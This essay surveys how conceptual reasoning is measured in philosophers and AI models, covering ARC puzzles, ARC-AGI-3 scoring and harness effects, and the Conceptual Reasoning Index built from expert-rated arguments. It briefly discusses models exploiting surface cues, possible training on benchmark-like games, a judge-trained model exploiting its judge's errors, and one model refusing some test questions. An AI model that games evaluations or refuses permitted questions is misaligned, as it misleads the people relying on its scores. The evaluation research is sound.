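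Philosophers remain divided even after long argument. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked almost 1,800 of them many standard questions. On the footbridge version of the trolley problem, 56 per cent said not to push and 22 per cent said to push. On free will, 59 per cent thought it was compatible with physical law fixing everything people do, 19 per cent thought people have free will but could not if physical law fixed everything they do, and 11 per cent thought there is no free will. On a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy elsewhere, 40 per cent said the traveller dies and 35 per cent said the traveller survives. The remaining respondents to each question gave other answers or were undecided.

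If a tester used the most popular answers to these three questions as an answer key, the philosophers who supplied the key would average only 52 per cent. If three in a hundred changed their minds about the machine, the answer in the key would change. The test would give no marks for an excellent argument for pushing, but would often give full marks for guessing. Because the test would be so noisy, a weak correlation between its scores and intelligence would not be evidence of a separate ability.

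The tester could keep only the questions on which philosophers mostly agree. In the survey, for example, 77 per cent would not enter a machine that provides any experience one likes. But agreement can come from shared teaching, as it may have among the Warsaw students.

Philosophers may not agree on what a test of moral expertise should measure. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports the views of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it, but they disagreed about what it consists of.

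## Abstraction puzzles given to people and to AI systems

Puzzles about shapes and patterns usually have agreed answers, unlike philosophers' thought experiments. These puzzles test concept formation, as clinical sorting tests do, and both people and AI systems can attempt them. AI systems have improved at them very quickly, so researchers now have to ask whether a system that solves a puzzle has formed a concept.

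### Matrices, Bongard problems and ARC grids

The best-known matrix puzzles are Raven's matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938. In a simple example, the three rows of a grid contain circles, squares and triangles, and the three columns contain one, two and three shapes per cell. The bottom right cell is empty, and the person has to choose the figure with three triangles to fill it.

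The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised puzzles that are more like the jar of buttons described earlier. Six pictures on the left share a property that six pictures on the right lack, and the person has to say what it is. For example, every picture on the left might have a dot inside a shape, while every picture on the right has a dot outside one. The puzzles don't come with answer options, so nobody can solve them by elimination.

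The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right. People see the colours, but AI models usually receive a number from 0 to 9 for each cell. The table shows an invented puzzle based on a real one that Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

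| | First grid | What a model receives | Second grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | green, green, blue, green, green | 3 3 1 3 3 | blue |
| Example 2 | blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | red |
| Example 3 | yellow, green, blue | 4 3 1 | green |
| Test | red, red, red, yellow, red, red, red | 2 2 2 4 2 2 2 | ? |

A person might solve it like this:

1. In the first example, blue is the colour in the middle, and it is also the only colour that appears once. Either could be the rule.
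2. In the second example, all three colours appear once, so the rule can't simply be to pick the colour that appears once. Red is in the middle.
3. In the third example, green is in the middle, so the rule still works.
4. The middle cell of the test row is yellow, so the answer is a single yellow cell.

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from a small amount of experience, as Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) explain in *PotARCin*. In ARC, the examples are the experience and the rule is the skill. A chess program may beat everyone after playing millions of games, but that is little evidence of how quickly it could learn a different game. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that require only basic ideas about objects, numbers and space, which he thought were close to what people are born with. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other answers shouldn't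 help much.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, introduced ARC-style puzzles grouped by 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept had ten puzzles, each with three test grids. A person who understands what "inside" means should be able to solve most of the "inside and outside" puzzles, even though their colours, shapes and rules differ. People were far ahead of AI systems at the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), by Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, still found a large gap between people and GPT-4, then one of the best models.

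AI systems soon closed the gap with people. After a 2024 competition on the original ARC puzzles, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 got 76 per cent right on its low-effort setting and 88 per cent on its high-effort one. People had averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

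The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had already released a very different test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of simple games with no instructions, so players have to discover what each action does and what the goal is. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, which means that at least some people solved each one.

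The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a person:

score for a level = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions used by the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and a model needed 20, the model would score 25 per cent. If the model needed 100, it would score 1 per cent. A model can therefore get a very low total even if it solved levels, because it used many more actions than the person did.

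The table gives scores on ARC Prize's standard setup. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter by the commentator Alberto.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 |

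In a second setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. An EconoTimes article still reported both scores on 28 October 2026. They may no longer be the highest, because companies have since released newer models. By late November, IT之家's weekly summary of model rankings, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that gives a model the current state of the game, carries out its moves, and determines what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write when it uses the standard harness. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

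With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent, even when they set the reasoning effort to "none". Most of Astra's difficulty with the standard harness was probably in keeping track of what it had learned, because a better memory wouldn't help much if it couldn't discover the rules.

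The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because they all take the test under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. Sol had scored 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The 7.8 and 38.3 per cent scores may not be directly comparable either, because OpenAI's announcement, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes the gain as a tripling, while a rise from 7.8 to 38.3 would be almost fivefold.

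The adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. Chollet distinguishes general settings that anyone can use from harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. A custom harness can make a model look much better at learning than it is. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game.

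ARC Prize also found that Astra, using the adapter, took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but the result is still strong evidence that Astra can learn a new game from very little experience of it. However, the action count excludes anything the model learned in training, which is the hardest part to compare with people.

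### The rules behind correct answers

A correct answer doesn't show which rule produced it. In a 2025 study, Beger and colleagues asked the models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give an answer and the rule they had used for each of the 480 test grids in ConceptARC. The researchers judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, a different one that still fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit.

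On the real puzzle about the middle colour, a person wrote that the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, put them in ascending order, and choose the second if there was more than one. That rule gives the right answer for every row in the invented puzzle above. In the second example, 1, 2 and 3 all appear once, and the second smallest is 2, which is red. But for a row of red, yellow and green (2, 4, 3), the rule would give green, while the middle colour is yellow. The rule depends on the arbitrary numbers used to represent the colours.

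o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right when it received the puzzles as text and could run computer code, compared with 73 per cent for people, who saw pictures. About 27 per cent of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. But the researchers couldn't classify the rule for another 19 per cent of people's correct grids, so the true gap could be smaller than the published one. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 per cent, about the same as o3's.

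People also couldn't have used shortcuts based on the numbers, because they never saw them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they received the puzzles as text, which nobody has tested. Their main argument, that researchers shouldn't infer humanlike abstraction from a score alone, doesn't depend on what people would do with text.

A small experiment with a later model, GPT-5.2, supports their concern. When they replaced the numbers with symbols such as "?" and "@", its scores in two runs on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. A model that had learned only about colours and shapes should have done equally well, unless the symbols were harder for it to read.

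Scores can also underestimate what a model understands, because it can find the rule and still fail to draw the answer. When the three models were given the puzzles as pictures, o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. The figures for Gemini were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. Models often got the grid's size wrong, and even with text they struggled to reproduce large, complicated grids.

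### Whether solving a puzzle shows that a concept was formed

The best reason to think that AI models can reason abstractly is that they now solve puzzles they can't simply have memorised, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for official scores. While playing these games, Astra also invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each one. We would expect this from a system that had worked out how a game functioned, and it is hard to explain as luck.

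Some evidence also comes from models' internal representations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles based on ConceptARC's 16 concepts and compared how the model Qwen3.5-27B represented them. Suppose two puzzles involve moving objects and a third involves recolouring them. If the model represents puzzles by what the solver has to do, its representations of the first two should be more like each other than like the third. In one layer of the model, this was true in 73 per cent of such comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was still 72 per cent when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar.

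This suggests that the model had something like general ideas of moving and recolouring. But its representations were less clearly organised by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", where the figure was 64.5 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they have not shown the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

One objection is that models may succeed by trying many possible rules until one fits. ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted actions, but it doesn't penalise a model for considering any number of rules between actions. I don't think searching this way would by itself show that no concept was formed, since a person working through the coloured rows above also proposes and rejects rules. The relevant test is whether the final rule works in new cases.

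Heavy training on similar puzzles is a more serious problem. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Training on similar games would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that Anthropic trained the model this way.

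Mondorf and colleagues trained a tiny network, with no knowledge of language, on examples from their new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for only 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58 per cent, more than any of the language models they tested. The comparison is not a fair one, because those models received only three examples, but it shows that a high score can come from extra experience of a puzzle, which Chollet wanted his test not to reward.

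Models may also rely on surface cues, which can produce a rule that works for some grids and fails for others. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten for only 23 per cent. Some of these failures may be slips. A model that had the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right 60 per cent of the time. Slips that rare can't explain most of the gap between 93 and 23 per cent, so the model often seems to have had only part of the rule, or none of it.

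A person who has formed a concept can usually use it in several ways, so Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five newer models on five uses of each rule: writing a program that applies it, recognising pairs of grids that follow it, inventing a new pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from the second grid in a pair to a possible first one. On public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the models got 63 to 89 per cent of the ordinary answers right, but passed all five tests for 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests for 1 to 8 per cent.

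These figures make the models look worse than they are. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Most of the models also ran on low-effort settings. Nobody gave the five tests to people for comparison, and many people can't write a computer program.

The researchers also found that models often made mistakes on other tests of a puzzle after writing a correct program for it. They interpret this as models contradicting their own rules, but each test took place in a new conversation, so the model had to find the rule again and may have found a different one. The mistakes still count against a stable grasp of the rule, but they are not the same as a person stating a rule and then ignoring it.

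A single correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a solver has formed a concept. Success across many new grids and several uses of the rule is much stronger evidence. By that standard, the best models probably form some concepts, though less reliably than their headline scores suggest.

### Fixed rules and contested concepts

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page describes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", which fits the usual view that concept formation is part of fluid reasoning. A perfect score on them would show only that a system was good at finding rules, and conceptual reasoning also involves questions that have no fixed rule to find.

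A Bongard problem about knowledge would have six cases on the left in which somebody knows something and six on the right in which nobody does. A philosopher designing it would have to decide where to put a man who is looking at the only real barn in an area full of fakes. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows it is a barn, so they would have to settle part of that argument before they had a puzzle to solve.

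In an ARC puzzle, the solver can assume the examples are correct. One ConceptARC puzzle did have a misplaced cell, but Beger and colleagues could call it an error because the designers had a definite rule in mind. Philosophers sometimes reject examples too. Someone who thinks people never deserve blame for what they could not have avoided may decide that the man in the locked room is not to blame after all. But nobody designed the concept of blame with a rule in mind, so another philosopher can accept the example and reject the principle instead.

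Both activities involve choosing between rules that fit the same examples. In the coloured rows, "the middle colour" and Claude's rule about numbers both fit, and a new row of red, yellow and green would show which is right because the designer knows the answer. Two theories of knowledge can also agree on every familiar case. A philosopher can invent a new case on which they differ, but people may disagree about that case too. Skill at ARC puzzles should help a philosopher invent such a case and work out what each theory implies about it. It is less clear that this skill would help in deciding which theory to give up. Whether the two skills improve together in AI systems is a separate empirical question.

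## Expert-rated arguments and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index tests how well AI models reason about questions that, unlike ARC puzzles, have no known answer, such as whether people have free will. It is the most direct attempt so far to measure conceptual reasoning, and more than half of a model's score depends on experts' ratings of arguments.

### Rating arguments in context

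*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no accessible answer and no widely accepted method, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Whether GPT-5 is conscious is a conceptual question, while whether a chemical causes cancer is not. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, mathematicians can prove that certain requirements for a voting rule contradict each other, but they can't prove which requirements a fair rule should meet.

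They work around the missing answer key by rating arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but its supporters and opponents can often agree that an objection to it is serious. Agreeing is easier if they know what the objection is responding to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob replies that it fails when the amounts of good at stake are infinite. His objection is solid if Alice has said nothing about infinite amounts, but nearly irrelevant if she has limited her theory to finite ones.

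The dataset therefore pairs each position, which may be one line or a long essay, with critiques that try to refute it. The positions come from books, magazines, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version. The experts rated the critiques without seeing their sources, though they could often tell when a language model had written one.

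### Getting an "ought" from an "is"

Many philosophers believe that facts alone never imply what anybody ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to refute this with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Both look like plain descriptions, one of what a woman believes and the other of how accurate her beliefs are, so the argument seems to derive an "ought" from facts.

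One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall on a scale from 0 to 1. Premise 1 uses the word only to report what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept that report, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the same critique 0.9. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that premise 1 describes a belief, but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and that this was a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They could get models to reason more thoroughly by showing them rated examples first, but this prevented only some of these failures.

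A better critique is that premise 2 implies a moral claim. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Nobody could confirm premise 2 without first deciding whether Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

The two critiques reach the same conclusion in similar words, so a judge cannot tell them apart by wording or by whether the conclusion sounds right. This makes the example a good test. It is also an unusually clear case, because the mistake in the bad critique is close to a logical error.

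### Seven ratings for each critique

The experts rate every critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways.

| Rating | What the expert asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's statements are true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader tell exactly what it is arguing? |
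| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

The overall rating starts from centrality times strength, roughly the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. The expert then adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors. An entirely correct critique can still score 0 overall if its points don't matter.

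According to one position, approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because voters can be honest without thinking about strategy. One critique is that a voter who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C still has to think strategically, because she does better to vote for A alone if she is sure that C will lose. One expert gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. These scores may differ only because the first expert had in mind a large claim that the critique damages, and the second a smaller claim that it almost destroys. Multiplying centrality by strength gives nearly the same result for both experts (0.34 and 0.32), and both gave an overall rating of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they use only the product when they score models.

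### Scoring a model's ratings

The 2025 paper mainly scored models on whether they put critiques of the same position in the right order. The measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error. For two critiques that an expert rated differently, the error is:

- 0 if the model also rates the better critique higher;
- the difference between the expert's two ratings if the model rates the worse critique higher;
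- half that difference if the model rates them equally.

Emery Cooper, who rated almost every critique, gave the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia 0 and 1. If a model rates the bad one 0.9 and the good one 0.8, its error is 1 − 0 = 1. If it rates both 0.9, its error is 0.5. If it rates the bad one 0.9 and the good one 0.95, its error is 0, even though 0.9 is far too high for the bad one. If Cooper rated a pair 0.45 and 0.43, the error is at most 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may not mean anything. The final score averages the errors over all pairs for each position, then over all positions.

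A model that guesses gets half the pairs wrong, so its expected error is half the average difference between the expert's ratings of the two critiques in a pair. Guessing scored 0.173, so that average difference was about 0.35. The table shows some results from 2025, each with an uncertainty of about ±0.02. All these models are now old.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
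| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

GPT-5's error was a little less than half that of guessing, and the lowest-ranked models did no better than chance. The 2025 dataset contained 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and the researchers have since expanded it considerably.

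### The three tests in the index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combined this dataset with two other tests. Four of the six authors work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two at Anthropic. They want AI to help with questions about AI risk, many of which experiments can't settle, and they needed a way to tell whether models were getting better at such questions.

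The largest component is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset of rated arguments. It now has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 ratings. The scoring has also changed. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Unlike the ranking error, this correlation compares critiques of different positions as well as critiques of the same position.

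ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In a typical item, one copy of the model gives the probability of a claim A, and another copy gives the probability that A and a second claim B are both true. For example, A might be that insects are conscious, and B that most philosophers will believe this by 2100. To be consistent, the second probability can't be higher than the first. People break the same rule in the Linda problem, but here nobody can look up the claims' probabilities. Language models wrote almost 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

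DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) covers situations in which someone can predict what an agent will do, or in which the agent is dealing with copies of itself. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box, and has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the clear box. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, so DTBench includes this kind of question among its 130 questions about models' attitudes. According to Epoch AI, those questions do not count towards the score.

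The 407 questions that do count have objectively correct answers. An invented example is what evidential decision theory recommends if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. This theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, and people who think the theory is wrong can still agree that it recommends this.

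Such questions are not conceptual by the researchers' definition, because they have answer keys. The constraints in ACCoRD are not conceptual either, since they are rules of probability and preference, though they often apply to conceptual claims. A model could be perfectly consistent and still have absurd beliefs. Both tests probably measure skills that conceptual reasoning requires, but only LMCA has a model evaluate an argument.

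### The scores of August 2026

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) is a weighted average, with 60 per cent for LMCA and 20 per cent for each of the other two. A score of 0 means random guessing, and 100 would mean a perfect score on all three. No model can be expected to reach 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise that even an ideal judge would fail to predict. From how well the experts agree with each other, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore:

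0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 51 + 20 + 20 = 91

The figure of 85 also gives a rough reliability for the ratings. Even an error-free judge can correlate with noisy ratings only up to the square root of their reliability, so a correlation of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.85² = 0.72. That is respectable for ratings of philosophical arguments and similar to the highest estimates for the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test.

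As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. It must still have much room to improve on arguments or consistency, since the best models have almost nothing left to gain on DTBench. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the DTBench questions correctly. Guessing gets 40 per cent, so its score was about 97 on a scale where guessing counts as 0. If Opus 5 did equally well, 19 of its 73.6 points came from DTBench and the other 54 came from LMCA and ACCoRD, where an ideal model would get 71.

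Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues expect the best models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027, though they call this a loose estimate. They published these scores before GPT-6 Astra's release, so Opus 5 may no longer be the highest-scoring model.

The top model comes from the company that collaborated on the index, but the collaboration probably does not explain the model's rank. An OpenAI model came first in the 2025 ranking, and the researchers do not publish LMCA but give access on request.

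### Whether better models judge arguments better

If judging arguments is general capability applied to philosophy, models that are better in general should also judge arguments better. In 2025 they mostly did, with a company's newer models usually beating its older ones and its larger models usually beating its smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, because training a model to please its users could make it worse at criticism, and safety training could make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

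The ranking had a few exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet placing ahead of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.103 against 0.111), but most were small enough to be noise. Almost any AI test would be expected to agree with other rankings, since Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. The steady rise in the CRI is also weak evidence, because newer models are better at nearly everything, and Epoch's index of general capabilities has also risen linearly since September 2024.

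The 2026 results include some better evidence for a separate ability. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the CRI than another model from the same company. If the index measured only general capability, this should rarely happen except by chance. Chance could explain some of these results, because a margin of error of about two points can easily reverse the order of two similar models. Fable 5 also refused to answer some questions, and the researchers substituted Opus 5's answers, so Fable 5's score partly reflects the performance of Opus 5, which scored higher.

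The 2025 paper also suggests that training may improve some kinds of reasoning more than others. Since late 2024, companies have trained "reasoning" models to work through problems at length before answering, which has brought rapid progress in mathematics and programming. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without this kind of reasoning. The reasoning version judged arguments better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one. Its average error was only about 0.001 lower, compared with a gap of 0.093 between GPT-5 and guessing.

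Their best guess is that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that the training does not carry over to conceptual questions. If so, mathematical and conceptual reasoning would be at least partly separate in these models. But the prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the versions without special training also wrote out some reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that the training added little beyond this, not that reasoning is useless for judging arguments. Some pairs were also two different models, which may have differed in ways other than this training.

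Later results suggest that reasoning does help models judge arguments, at least stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error was 0.065 when it gave a rating immediately and 0.050, almost a quarter lower, when it reasoned first. The error for Qwen 3.6-27B, a much weaker model from Alibaba, fell only from 0.108 to 0.100. The test was small, and it compared reasoning with no reasoning, which is a different comparison from the one in 2025.

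### Training a model on expert ratings

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, members of the LMCA project trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the experts' ratings. The model read a position and a critique and had to answer immediately with a digit from 0 to 9. The researchers calculated the rating as the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than using the most likely digit. If the model gave 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the rating would be 7.

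During training, the researchers adjusted a small set of added weights to move the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised much less than large ones. They divided the critiques into training and test sets in five ways, and the model went through each training set three times. One training set contained only 343 critiques.

In all five cases, the trained model did better than the original Qwen on critiques it had not seen. It closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus could reason before answering, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version improved much more when trained for twelve passes instead of three, even though the researchers had set aside some of its training critiques for checking.

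| Ranking error on one test set | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After three passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the experts had rated 58 critiques written by language models at 0.1 or less. Before training, Qwen rated 29 per cent of these at 0.9 or more, along with 10 per cent of the human-written critiques that the experts had rated just as low. After training, it rated none of the critiques in either group that highly.

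The original model may have given high ratings to fluent, confident writing even when the argument was weak. Another possible reason is that the researchers used AI judges to choose which machine-written critiques to include, and deliberately kept some that the judges overrated. Qwen may then have learned only to give lower ratings to text in the style of language models, which would reduce its error without making it better at evaluating the arguments.

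To check this, the researchers reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage on the reworded versions. In Mandarin it did worse than the original model on two of the five test sets, but the version trained for longer improved almost as much in Mandarin as in English, so it had not simply memorised English phrases. It could still be using cues that survive translation, such as how specific a critique is or whether it gives an example. A stricter test would change one step in each good critique so that the argument fails, and leave everything else the same.

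It seems unlikely that 343 ratings could teach a model to reason about philosophy from scratch. The researchers think that the original Qwen already had much of the skill and that training drew it out. If so, the gap between Qwen and Opus was partly like the gap between someone who could find a weak premise but doesn't look for one and someone who does look. In people, that would be a difference in thinking disposition.

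Qwen may also have learned the experts' conventions. Under their rubric, experts read a position fairly literally and judge a critique mainly by the plausible reading under which it does worst, so a critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings should get a very low rating. The 2025 prompt for overall ratings left these rules out, so a model could reason well and still rank critiques differently from the experts. But the missing rules are unlikely to explain why Qwen gave 0.9 to so many critiques that the experts thought worthless.

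The researchers tested only argument-judging, so their results don't show whether Qwen's scores in mathematics and science also changed. An improvement in argument-judging alone would be a selective change, but training usually has selective effects. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of tests, but on four models trained to avoid large gambles with their own resources rather than to judge arguments. Conceptual reasoning and general knowledge both hardly changed, so the results don't show whether one can change without the other. However, the models agreed somewhat less often with evidential decision theory on DTBench's attitude questions. A model's opinions about contested problems can therefore shift without much change in how well it reasons, which is a good reason to leave those opinions out of the index.

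### How far to trust the ratings

LMCA depends heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are only 679 more ratings than arguments, so at least 782 arguments, more than half, have a single rating. For these, a model's score depends on agreeing with one expert. A model trained on Cooper's ratings could score above the supposed ceiling of 85 by learning her personal habits of judgement.

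The other experts broadly agree with her. In the 2025 version, Caspar Oesterheld also rated 209 critiques. On these, his ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on a measure that combines all seven scales, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Four to six experts also rated a random set of 52 critiques independently, then discussed them for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Afterwards, all but a few of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. Most had arisen because the experts had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail, not because their philosophical views differed. In one case, the experts agreed closely on a critique's strength despite having opposite opinions of its conclusion.

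One of the disagreements that remained was about a critique of the view that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs just after birth. Both live with the same limits, so according to the critique, it is odd to call one of them free to walk and the other unfree. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while the three other experts rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how convincing the comparison was.

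The experts almost all agreed about Aunt Dahlia, where the mistake was close to a logical error, but they disagreed here, where the verdict depended on an intuition about a case. If this pattern is general, LMCA is most reliable for the part of conceptual reasoning that existing tests of deduction come closest to measuring. Cooper and colleagues did find that intuitions caused much less disagreement than interpretation, but they add that other raters might have produced different results.

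Four of the six raters co-wrote the 2025 paper, and they worked from a shared rubric. Their agreement could partly reflect a shared idea of what a good argument looks like, including a preference for literal reading and explicit steps. A philosopher who thinks critics should put a position in its best form before criticizing it might rate the arguments quite differently.

Another weakness is that a critique's style can hint at its rating. In the 2025 version, critiques written by language models were disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warned that a model could do well in "meaningless ways" by picking up on such differences. The current score may be more vulnerable to this than the ranking error was, because it also compares critiques of different positions. A model could get some credit just for giving machine-written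 critiques low ratings across all positions.

Philosophers have to think of arguments as well as judge them. To test this, the researchers have one model write a new critique of a position and a second model rate it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their ratings. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but the index does not yet include them. Unlike ordinary judging, this method carries the risk that a model trained against an AI judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of arguing better.

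The index also averages its three tests without evidence that they correlate more strongly than general capability predicts. The average alone can't establish that the tests have anything in common beyond general capability.

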